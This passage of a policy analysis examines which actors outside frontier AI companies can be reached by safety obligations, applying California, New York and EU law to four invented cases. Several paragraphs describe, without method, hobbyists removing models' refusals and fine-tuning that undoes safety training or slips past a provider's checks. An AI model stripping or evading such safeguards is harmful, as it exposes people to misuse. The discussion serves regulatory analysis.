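# Which actors outside the frontier AI companies can be reached by safety obligations

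## Who works on AI outside the largest companies, and when a duty reaches them

Safety obligations for artificial intelligence are duties to address the harm a model might cause, such as testing it before release or reporting accidents afterwards. Legislators have aimed most of them at frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) supports starting with these companies because they have the money and skill to act. But university groups, small firms, hobbyists and volunteers also build, alter and distribute capable models. Whether the law should bind them is a separate question from whether it can reach them in practice, which depends on some technical facts, how many of them there are, and what anyone could do to them if they refused to comply.

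### Open weights, fine-tuning and training compute

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change.

Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that open source traditionally means the data, code and methods are public as well as the weights, so an outsider could rebuild the model from scratch. Few AI releases go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none described its training data as the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open-source software, expects.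 The weights matter most for safety duties, because a person who has them needs nothing more from the company that made them.

Other than running downloaded weights, the most common thing to do with them is fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of new examples so that a general model becomes good at something specific, such as medical notes. The company that trained the original model is then the upstream developer, and the person who modifies it is the downstream developer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that further training can also undo a model's safety training, the stage at which its developer taught it to refuse dangerous requests.

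Fine-tuning is cheap, and a little arithmetic shows how cheap. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run uses. A common rule of thumb puts it at

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. Take a model with 8 billion parameters whose upstream developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That run used about 7 × 10^23 operations. A small firm that fine-tunes all the weights on 100 million tokens of its own uses about 5 × 10^18, which is 150,000 times less. Many laws use a compute threshold to decide which models carry duties, and a run of this size falls far below any threshold meant for frontier models. It can still change the model's behaviour a good deal.

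### How many models, and whose

Hugging Face, a platform where users publish models and data, is the main public host of open weights. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of the platform's summer review by the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, gives the total as 2.43 million at the start of the year and 2.96 million seven months later. That is a net gain of about 2,500 models a day, and no agency could read the documentation for that many, let alone test them.

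A great many of these are derivatives, meaning modified or repackaged versions of someone else's model. The most popular starting point is Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research, quoting the summer review, gives 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 more added each day. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the platform's autumn review. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that the figure was above 300,000. The counts probably differ because they define "derivative" differently. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring review, counted 113,000 under a strict definition and over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. Anyone who drafts a duty for "derivative models" will have the same difficulty defining the term.

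Most of the models there are hardly used. In the summer figures, 85.6 per cent of models had fewer than 200 downloads in total, and 1.5 per cent of the repositories (the pages that each hold one model) accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. The spring review put the little-used share at only about half, so the two editions presumably counted differently, but both show that use is highly concentrated. A duty that applied only above some level of real use would therefore cover perhaps 44,000 repositories instead of three million. That is still a large number, but a well-staffed regulator might be able to handle it. However, downloads are a poor measure of danger, because automated systems inflate them and a competent attacker needs to download a useful model only once.

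*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on who stands behind the models, using the download history of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Hugging Face's spring review draws on it. Industry's share of downloads fell from around 70 per cent before 2022 to roughly 37 per cent in 2025, while the share of independent developers, those with no company or university behind them, rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Much of the independents' work is as intermediaries, compressing large models to run on ordinary machines, adapting them and passing them on. A count of uploaders instead of downloads would look different, very likely with more individuals in it. It is also becoming less clear who counts as an uploader. 凤凰网 reports that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in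 September 2026.

A small part of this population publishes models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is the most detailed count. The researchers searched Hugging Face for such models from January 2024 to early March 2026, used a language model to sort 17,727 candidates, and identified 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies. At least 1,055 producers made the originals, and 61 per cent of these producers published only one. They published about 89 originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month after it, once new software had automated the work. No human checked the sorting, and the search left out other model platforms and private copies, so the totals could be too high or too low.

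An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 language models on the same site, or about 1.7 per cent. That is close to the 10a Labs total, which gives some reassurance about the order of magnitude, although the periods differ and the agreement may be partly luck. Either way, the models number in the low tens of thousands, and the people who make the originals number in the low thousands at most. A regulator could contact a group of that size directly if it had their addresses.

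### Four tests of reach

A duty reaches an actor if it applies to them, someone can find them, they have something to lose by ignoring it, and they can do what it requires. If any of these conditions fails, the duty has little practical effect.

Whether a duty applies to someone depends on how the rule defines who it covers and on where that person lives. A statute that covers "providers" who place a product on the market may leave out a person who gives a model away, and a national law may not reach a foreigner. Jurisdiction is a big problem here. According to Hugging Face, models from individuals, or from scattered groups with no clear geographic base, make up about half of all downloads on the platform. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models are often modified several times in different countries, which makes it hard to tell whose conduct caused a given harm.

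People who publish open-weight models are much easier to find than people who use them, which gives duties on publishing an initial advantage over duties on use. Publishing a model on a platform leaves at least an account behind, but someone who downloads the model and runs it at home leaves almost no trace, since the developer generally has no way to monitor its use.

A person may have money to lose, or a job, a grant, an account with ten thousand followers, or their liberty. Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they are too poor, too hidden or too distant for a court award to be collected from them, and the threat of damages does little to deter them. It also matters who can take these things away. A funder can stop a grant and a platform can close an account, but neither can do both.

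The fourth and last test, whether the actor can comply, is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues point out that downstream developers may not know enough about the underlying model to judge the risk of their own changes, while upstream developers cannot foresee every change that others will make. In April 2025 OpenAI was able to withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own servers. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published, so no one can recall the copies. Neither a hobbyist nor a company worth billions could comply with a duty to recall an open-weight model, though the company may well be able to comply with a duty to check the model before release. Whether hobbyists or universities "can be regulated" therefore depends on the specific duty.

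### Law, contract and custom

"Obligation" can mean a legal duty, a contract term or a voluntary norm, and these differ in who can enforce them. A legal duty binds everyone covered by a statute or court ruling, whether or not they agreed to it, and a regulator, a prosecutor or an injured person with a right to sue can enforce it. A contract term binds those who accepted it, and usually only the other party can act on a breach. Platform terms of service work this way, and grant conditions mostly do too. A voluntary norm, such as a research community's guideline on what to publish, is not legally binding, but colleagues may think less of a person who ignores it or decline to work with them.

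The same duty can take any of these forms. For example, Parliament could require a protein-design model to be checked for dangerous biological uses before publication, a funder could make the check a condition of a grant, or a conference could recommend it. A law covers the most people within one country. A contract covers fewer, but it crosses borders more easily, since a hobbyist in a country with no AI law still accepted the platform's terms on opening an account. However, the penalty for breaking a contract is often no worse than the end of the relationship, and contracts are weaker still where nobody watches for breaches. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence expressly forbade it.

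### Four cases

The tests are easier to apply to particular people than to categories. The four people below are invented, but judging by the figures, there are probably many real people like each of them.

The first is a university laboratory in the United States that builds a protein-design model on a federal grant and publishes the weights alongside a paper. 凤凰网 reports about 14,800 releases of scientific models of this general kind on Hugging Face between 1 January and 20 November 2026, up from about 6,200 in the same months of 2025. The laboratory is easy to find because its researchers sign the paper, the funder has a record of the award, and the university employs everyone involved. The researchers have a lot to lose, including the grant, future grants, their jobs and their reputations, and the university could lose other federal funding. They know the biology well but may not know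 how to test a model for misuse. The first test is the doubtful one, because it is not obvious which existing duty covers a file of weights that contains no organism and has not left the computer.

The next example is a startup of twelve people that fine-tunes an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters and sells the result as a security-testing tool, which looks for weaknesses in a client's network before a criminal finds them. It is a registered company, and its customers, bank and cloud provider all know who runs it. It could lose contracts and investment or go out of business, although the founders' own savings are normally safe because the company is a separate legal person. It struggles to comply because it has no legal department and knows only what the upstream developer published about the model. Its product is also hard to judge from outside, because honest security firms and criminals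 may both have reason to want a model that will discuss attacks. 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools among 1,643 public applications built on models without refusals. It classed a quarter of the 1,643 applications as plainly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

Pseudonymous hobbyists are hard to reach with safety obligations. Such a person, working alone and unpaid, alters an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses requests, and uploads it under an invented name. A home computer is enough for much of this work, since 41 per cent of the entries in the 10a Labs data have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits consumer hardware. At first only the platform can identify the uploader, and it may have only an e-mail address and a record of connections. A court with jurisdiction could order an internet provider to match that record to a household, provided that the hobbyist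 took no precautions. Until they are identified, hobbyists face no real threat of fines or prison. They risk only an account and some standing among fellow enthusiasts, and the majority, who upload a single altered model, risk hardly even that. Yet hobbyists could comply with a ban on uploading more easily than anyone, by not uploading. Once a model has been uploaded, it is harder to withdraw, because other users make on average 2.4 repackaged copies of each original, and these remain when a host removes the original.

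The last is a volunteer who maintains a widely used library for running models, which is shared code that loads the weights and produces the output. Thousands of companies may depend on it without paying for it. GitHub, the main platform for shared code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, according to Özcan and colleagues. Maintainers are usually easy to find, because every change to the code carries a name or a long-standing handle, and GitHub and often an employer know the person behind it. But they earn little or nothing from the work, and mostly stand to lose reputation and control of the project. A maintainer under pressure can stop working on the project, and much of the harm then falls on users. Because the maintainer does not train or modify any model, duties on upstream and downstream developers may not cover the library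 at all. A maintainer with enough time can repair a reported security flaw as part of ordinary work, but cannot know which models strangers load into the library or for what purpose.

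## The case for duties on the largest developers only

California, New York and the European Union have all passed AI safety laws that leave most of the four people just described alone, largely by design. Two arguments support that choice. The argument from proportion is that the gravest risks appear first in a handful of rich companies, so a regulator with few experts should assign them to those companies. The argument from openness is that duties on small developers would slow research and leave control of AI with a few firms. Many people accept both arguments, but the two would conflict if hobbyists' models became as dangerous as the best closed models. The argument from proportion would then support extending the duties to hobbyists, while the argument from openness would still weigh against it.

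### Proportion

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that the law should regulate large AI companies instead of particular models or uses. Its sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Firms of that size can afford testers and security staff, and a regulator can get to know each of them. A wider rule would use up the time of the few officials who understand the technology. It would also burden startups more than large companies, which tends to concentrate the market further.

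Some proponents of limiting duties to the largest developers cite HB 1709, a bill on uses of AI that Texas considered until March 2025, as a warning about broad rules. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that materially affected a person's access to jobs, loans, health care and similar goods. They argue that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the platform's software chooses who sees the advertisement.

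Ball and Ramakrishnan also prefer company spending to training compute as a trigger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, the usual threshold in American bills. Compute is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a run that failed, and a statute has to specify whether those operations count. Annual spending is easier to check. A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already have ways to look through such arrangements, and with so few firms an attempt would be easy to notice.

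The claim that severe risk appears first in the largest companies is sound for dangers that depend on general ability, such as an AI agent that can carry out a cyberattack alone, because those companies build the most capable models. The claim is weaker for dangers that depend on specialised data. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave narrow systems out of their proposal, but in one of their examples, a modest model's non-public data on biological threats makes it dangerous when combined with a stronger model. The university's protein-design model is closer to this example than to a frontier chatbot, so its small budget is not good evidence that it is safe.

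### Openness

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), an essay for fast.ai, an organisation that teaches machine learning, makes an early version of the openness argument. It responds to a proposal to set safety standards for frontier models and license their development. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than they can for a computer or a pen, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model itself from the public and offer a restricted service instead. But people with the full model can do far more than people with the service, including using it to build the next model. Howard concludes that licensing would give a few companies a growing lead, and everyone else a strong reason to steal the weights or seek power inside those companies. Enforcement would eventually require surveillance of personal computers,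 since volunteers around the world can pool their machines to train a model. Howard would instead regulate high-risk applications, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure places such as chemical laboratories directly.

This argument would also exempt the largest companies from duties, at least while they are developing a model. Howard held that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model only calculates numbers until somebody uses it. That premise is less plausible now that developers run their own models as agents inside the company, often before any customer sees them. The California and New York laws both require large developers to assess the catastrophic risk of that internal use. Howard's worry about concentrated power does not depend on this premise.

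Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, applies that worry to countries without much computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of these have the chips that advanced AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters. For most other governments and firms, downloading someone else's weights is the only practical way to run a capable model under their own control. Gomes expects that if rich countries restricted open weights and offered nothing in return, users would turn to informal channels and to suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can audit them.

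The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees used forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but they do not measure what happens to misuse when a government restricts weights. A restriction that some people evade may still reduce total misuse. Gomes recommends chips whose workloads can be verified, safety tests before release, and liability for those who deploy modified models, and does not conclude that small actors should carry no duties.

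The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy brief of October 2026, applies the argument to American competition with China. Chinese models such as Qwen are popular starting points partly because American companies release open weights irregularly. The leading American companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which would let them cooperate against security threats without penalty. The brief proposes that any company using the safe harbour be required to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Small developers would get better models to build on and take on no new duties. The safe harbour would not protect small developers from lawsuits, because it covers only antitrust claims against the large companies.

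The strength of the openness argument against a duty depends largely on how much the duty costs. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a reasonable assumption for common data-centre hardware. The fine-tuning run described earlier, which used 5 × 10^18 operations, would then take three and a half hours and cost about $7. A one-day safety assessment at $500 would cost seventy times as much as the training, and many hobbyists would give up or ignore the rule. By contrast, a ban on publishing one narrow kind of model would cost nothing to anyone who did not want to publish one. The openness argument is therefore strong against requiring licences or testing for everyone, but much weaker against a narrow ban.

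### Thresholds in California and New York

At the same assumed price, a single training run at each of the main legal thresholds would cost roughly the following, excluding staff, failed experiments and data.

| Training compute | Where it applies | Rough cost of the run | Duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | European Union | $140,000 | Documentation, a summary of training data, a copyright policy |
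| 10^25 operations | European Union | $14 million | The duties above, plus risk assessment, model evaluations, cybersecurity and incident reports |
| 10^26 operations | California and New York | $140 million | A short transparency report and incident reports, with more for companies that have over $500 million in revenue |

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The AGORA database of AI laws gives the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a "frontier model" as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained one or begun to. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer must publish basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within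 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments at each release. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risk from its internal use of models. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon.

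The penalties cover fewer companies than the duties do. The penalty clause, quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), sets fines of up to $1 million per violation and names only large frontier developers. A company that crossed the compute threshold with $400 million in revenue would have to report incidents to the state but would face no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

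California's legislators made the argument from proportion in the statute itself, saying they wanted to follow the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They added that smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, taking into account the views of academics and the open-source community, among others. The legislature would have to act on that advice to change which developers are covered.

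New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now uses the same two tests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an earlier version defined a large developer by compute and that the amendment replaced this with revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a large developer faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. This filing requirement is the closest either state comes to the licences Howard opposed, and it applies only to the richest companies.

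The amended act still exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York state" to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426*). The act also exempts Empire AI, a state research consortium. A Massachusetts university that deployed a frontier model in New York would not qualify, and a New York university that sold access to one probably would not either.

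According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, California's law has no such exemption for universities. That could matter one day, because many research universities take in more than $500 million a year and would count as large developers if they trained a frontier model. At present, the $140 million computing bill keeps them outside the scope of both states' laws.

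Compute from earlier training counts towards the 10^26-operation threshold, but under the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions*, a person is a frontier developer only if they have themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing power on the model. California's definition has the same wording, so a hobbyist who spends $7 fine-tuning an open-weight model that cost $140 million to train is not a frontier developer in either state.

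### Thresholds and exemptions in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act covers many more developers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A specialised model above that threshold, such as one that forecasts the weather, is not covered. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes "systemic risk", meaning harm on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) put the number of providers worldwide above this higher threshold at 11. A developer who modifies another provider's model ordinarily takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the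 compute used to train the original.

A well-funded university group or a small company could afford a run of 10^23 operations, so exemptions matter more in the AI Act than in the American laws. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. The Act does not apply to systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. An individual who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes has no duties as a user. A provider can be an individual, and giving a model away can count as supplying it to the market, but only if it is done "in the course of a commercial activity". That condition is probably the Act's most important protection for most unpaid developers.

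The Act exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or covered by its transparency rules, such as those on synthetic images. The exemption for general-purpose models is narrower. Their open-source providers need not prepare technical documentation for authorities and downstream companies, but must still provide a training-data summary and a copyright policy. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations get no exemption.

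Under the guidelines, a licence that allows only research use does not count as open source, so a university that adds this term out of caution loses the relief. A developer who charges for hosted access to the model or funds it through advertising also loses the relief.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but left these exemptions in place. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the law firm Steptoe notes that it did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

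Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes two further changes that affect small developers. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover now get some of the relief that smaller firms already had, including simpler paperwork and lower caps on penalties. From 2 December 2026, the Act also prohibits AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to developers of any size, and open-source systems are not exempt. It covers systems designed to produce such material and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it because they lack reasonable safeguards.

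### The White House framework and accord

Federal policy in the United States has relied on voluntary commitments. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that a planned White House framework would vet the top models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for cybersecurity risks. Three unnamed people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. The White House had not yet published the framework, so the report is evidence only of what officials intended that month. In September, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reported that Congress was also moving to support American open-source models, with a bill that would promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

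The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, places its commitments on the companies themselves. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These commitments are close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, except that they are voluntary. The accord also covers firms that publish open weights, such as Meta, whereas the vetting plan, as reported, would not cover open models.

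An exemption for open models is different from an exemption for small developers. Very large companies publish some of the most capable open-weight models, and they have the money to test them first. The Manhattan Institute's proposal would require an independent evaluation before each such release, and the EU ends its open-source relief at 10^25 training operations. The vetting plan, as Dahlkamp and colleagues described it, would let a company worth billions avoid review of a model by publishing its weights. Proportionality doesn't justify that result, so a supporter would have to defend it on grounds of openness or competition with China.

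### The four cases under these laws

None of these laws places a safety duty on the university laboratory. Its protein-design model is not general enough to be a "foundation model" in California or New York, and it almost certainly used too little compute. Under the European guidelines, the model is not general-purpose because it does not generate language, images or video, and publishing it alongside a paper is hardly commercial. The research exemption may also help, though its "sole purpose" wording becomes harder to satisfy once companies download the weights for their own products. The laboratory is not covered because the drafters had general-purpose models in mind, and nobody has to assess whether its model could help someone design a toxin.

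The security startup is also far below the American thresholds. In Europe, its fine-tuning is about 50,000 times too small to make the company the provider of a new general-purpose model. Selling the tool to European clients makes it the provider of an AI system, so it is subject to the Act's prohibitions and perhaps to some transparency duties. A tool that probes networks with the client's permission is probably not high-risk under the Act. If that is right, the company has no duty to check whether its buyers are honest.

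The pseudonymous hobbyist is not a frontier developer, and a person who gives weights away as a pastime is probably not engaged in commercial activity. Of the rules here, only the European ban on intimate images might apply. The ban covers systems, and weights alone are a model, which needs further parts such as a user interface to become a system. A hobbyist who builds the model into a working "nudifier" app and earns money from advertising is therefore much more exposed than one who uploads only the weights. Even then, the authorities would have to identify the hobbyist.

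The library is not a model, and a company that combines it with a model and sells the result is the provider of the system. Any duties therefore fall on that company rather than on the library's maintainer.

### The gap between closed and open models

The main objection to exempting everyone else is that other developers soon match the capabilities of the largest closed developers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These figures are averages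 over tests, and a model can match a rival on a benchmark but do worse in practice. The real delay is also longer if companies have stronger models that they have not released. But even a delay twice as long would be short compared with the time legislation takes.

Suppose that a closed model becomes able to find and exploit serious software flaws without help, and its developer reports this to California as SB 53 requires. Half a year later, an open-weight model can do the same. If its developer used fewer than 10^26 operations to train it, which is plausible because training methods improve, neither California nor New York imposes any duty on that developer. New York once planned to cover models made by distillation, a cheap way to catch up by training a model to imitate a larger model's outputs, but MultiState reports that the final act leaves them out. The EU's lower threshold would formally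 cover more such models, wherever the developer is based, though enforcement may be another matter. Once the weights are public, hobbyists can remove the model's refusals, and the three laws place little or no duty on them.

The objection weakens the case for company duties less than it may seem to, because the developers of the leading open-weight models are themselves companies. Legislators could lower the thresholds to cover perhaps a few dozen firms instead of ten, without regulating hobbyists. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a second set of rules could cover firms behind the frontier while those firms remain few. They doubt that this would last if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and on how to regulate the remaining risk they write that "we do not have any very good answer". Strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they think such controls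 would probably fail without close cooperation between governments.

Their reply is to invest heavily in defence. Frontier companies would find the dangerous capability first, so everyone else would have some months to prepare before it became freely available. The best models would help, since a model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. Howard similarly argued in 2023 that securing DNA printers is a smaller and less intrusive job than restricting all the world's computers.

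This reply is fairly good for cybersecurity. Software companies can repair known flaws in days or weeks, and six months is enough to fix many of them, although hospitals and small firms are often slow to install repairs. The reply is much weaker for biological risks, because replacing laboratory equipment, stockpiling protective gear or developing a vaccine can take years, and a three-month lead would barely cover the planning.

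The reply also depends on defenders hearing about the danger in time, and the reporting rules inform some defenders better than others. State officials get incident reports within days and summaries of internal risk about every three months, which is as long as the gap Raschka measured. They may pass the information to other agencies. The public gets only annual reports, with details combined and names removed, and New York's first is not due until January 2028. Volunteers who maintain widely used libraries would therefore learn little from these laws about a new kind of attack, although they would have to do much of the repair work.

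## The case for duties on people who modify models

Even if a company obeys every law described so far, someone else can remove its model's safeguards a week after release, usually without coming under any duty. Williams and colleagues argue that rules on upstream developers alone can fail because downstream developers can make a model more capable or less safe than the version the upstream developer tested. They count as downstream developers both people who fine-tune a model and people who write software around it that lets it do more.

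Davidson and others measured how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as a given modification, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or having it choose among several draft answers. Most modifications raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

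Modifiers can also weaken safeguards, secretly or by accident. Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions without triggering the company's checks on their data. Another team found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the security startup might make its model less safe without knowing.

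Williams and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that verified cases of harm were "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. The evidence is firmer for synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the argument still depends more on what modifiers could do than on recorded cases.

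### Three policy options

Governments could place duties directly on people who modify models. Williams and colleagues list several, including registering with an authority, updating the model's documentation, testing the modified model, restoring its safeguards and reporting incidents. A regulator could then act against the person who made a dangerous change, and registration alone would show who is modifying models. But small firms might leave the market, or ignore the duties and hope nobody checks. If many modifiers had to write safety assessments, there would also be too few people qualified to write or review them.

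Alternatively, governments could require upstream developers to reduce the risk from later changes. A company might have to test how its model behaves after fine-tuning, vet customers before letting them modify it, or leave a safety margin for likely changes. This approach keeps the number of regulated firms small, and several companies already take some of these steps. However, the regulator would have no power over a modifier who evaded these measures. A company that is held responsible for other people's changes may also forbid them, or store its customers' conversations to protect itself.

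The mildest option is to clarify how negligence law applies and publish voluntary guidance, without passing new rules. Guidance costs little to publish and may help courts decide what reasonable care means, but someone determined to remove safeguards will ignore it. Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance immediately and addressing modification in any rules for upstream developers. They would add direct duties on modifiers only if harm from modified models continued despite these steps.

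Placing duties directly on modifiers requires a criterion for choosing among thousands of them. Ideally, it would track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to evade and leave most modifiers out. None of the criteria that Williams and colleagues consider meets all four conditions.

| Criterion | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier's revenue or staff | Easy to measure, and picks out those with resources | A poor guide to risk |
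| Compute or money spent on the change | Fairly easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards, and a modifier can stop just below the line |
| Fine-tuning on weapons-related data | Tracks some risks | Hard to separate from ordinary biology or chemistry |
| New abilities in the modified model | Close to the actual risk | Nobody can check until after the change |
| Size of the original model | Easy to measure if the developer discloses it | Ignores what the modifier did |

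Their own proposal combines several of these. The duties would apply only to someone who modifies an already regulated model and either knowingly makes a significant change to its safeguards or has another reason to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the upstream developer, much better performance on tasks in dangerous fields, or very heavy use of compute. The compute threshold might start at a tenth of the one for upstream developers. A modifier who met the test would have to register, describe the changes and the intended use, and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that effective measures were in place, such as keeping the model in a restricted setting.

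If the law regulated the startup's original model, these duties would probably apply to the startup, because its security tool has to discuss attacks that the original model won't. The startup could comply by giving its company details and showing that it sells only to clients whose networks it has permission to test. The duties would apply even more clearly to the hobbyist. But a hobbyist who registers gives up the pseudonym, and cannot restore the refusals without defeating the purpose of the model. For hobbyists, the proposal therefore amounts to a ban on publishing models without safeguards, and enforcing it would still require identifying the publisher. If the proposal built on the laws of California or New York, it would also miss most of the models hobbyists now modify, because those laws don't cover models as small as 8 billion parameters.

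Whether a software library's maintainer counts as modifying a model depends on what the library does. Software that only loads weights doesn't change the model, but Williams and colleagues count software that turns a model into an agent as a modification. Even so, responsibility falls more naturally on whoever connects that software to a particular model and releases the result.

### Lessons from medicines and aviation

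Regulators in other industries already place duties on people who copy or change an approved product. A company that makes a generic drug must show that the drug matches the original, for example in its active ingredient, dosage form and strength. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a manufacturer that alters an approved drug need only notify the regulator of a minor change, but needs permission for a major one that could affect safety, quality or efficacy.

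Aviation has a similar system. A commercial aircraft needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets safety rules. A company that wants to add fuel-saving winglets must get a supplemental certificate by showing that the whole aircraft remains safe with them attached. A fundamental redesign of the flight-control software may require a new type certificate.

Williams and colleagues draw two sensible lessons: regulators should judge a change by its effect on the whole product, and small changes should need less scrutiny than large ones. But drug and aircraft regulators compare the new version with an original they have already approved, and most AI models have no such approval. These regulators can also keep unapproved drugs out of pharmacies and unapproved aircraft out of the air, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can run a modified model.

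### The European one-third rule

Under the AI Act, someone can modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the one-third compute threshold mentioned earlier as an indicator of such a change.

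To apply the rule, the modifier first estimates the original model's compute, using the developer's figures or the formula introduced earlier, and divides it by three. The modifier then estimates the compute for the change in the same way and compares the two numbers. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the true figure. Suppose the startup fine-tunes its 8-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens, ten times as many as in the earlier example, and the original developer used 15 trillion:

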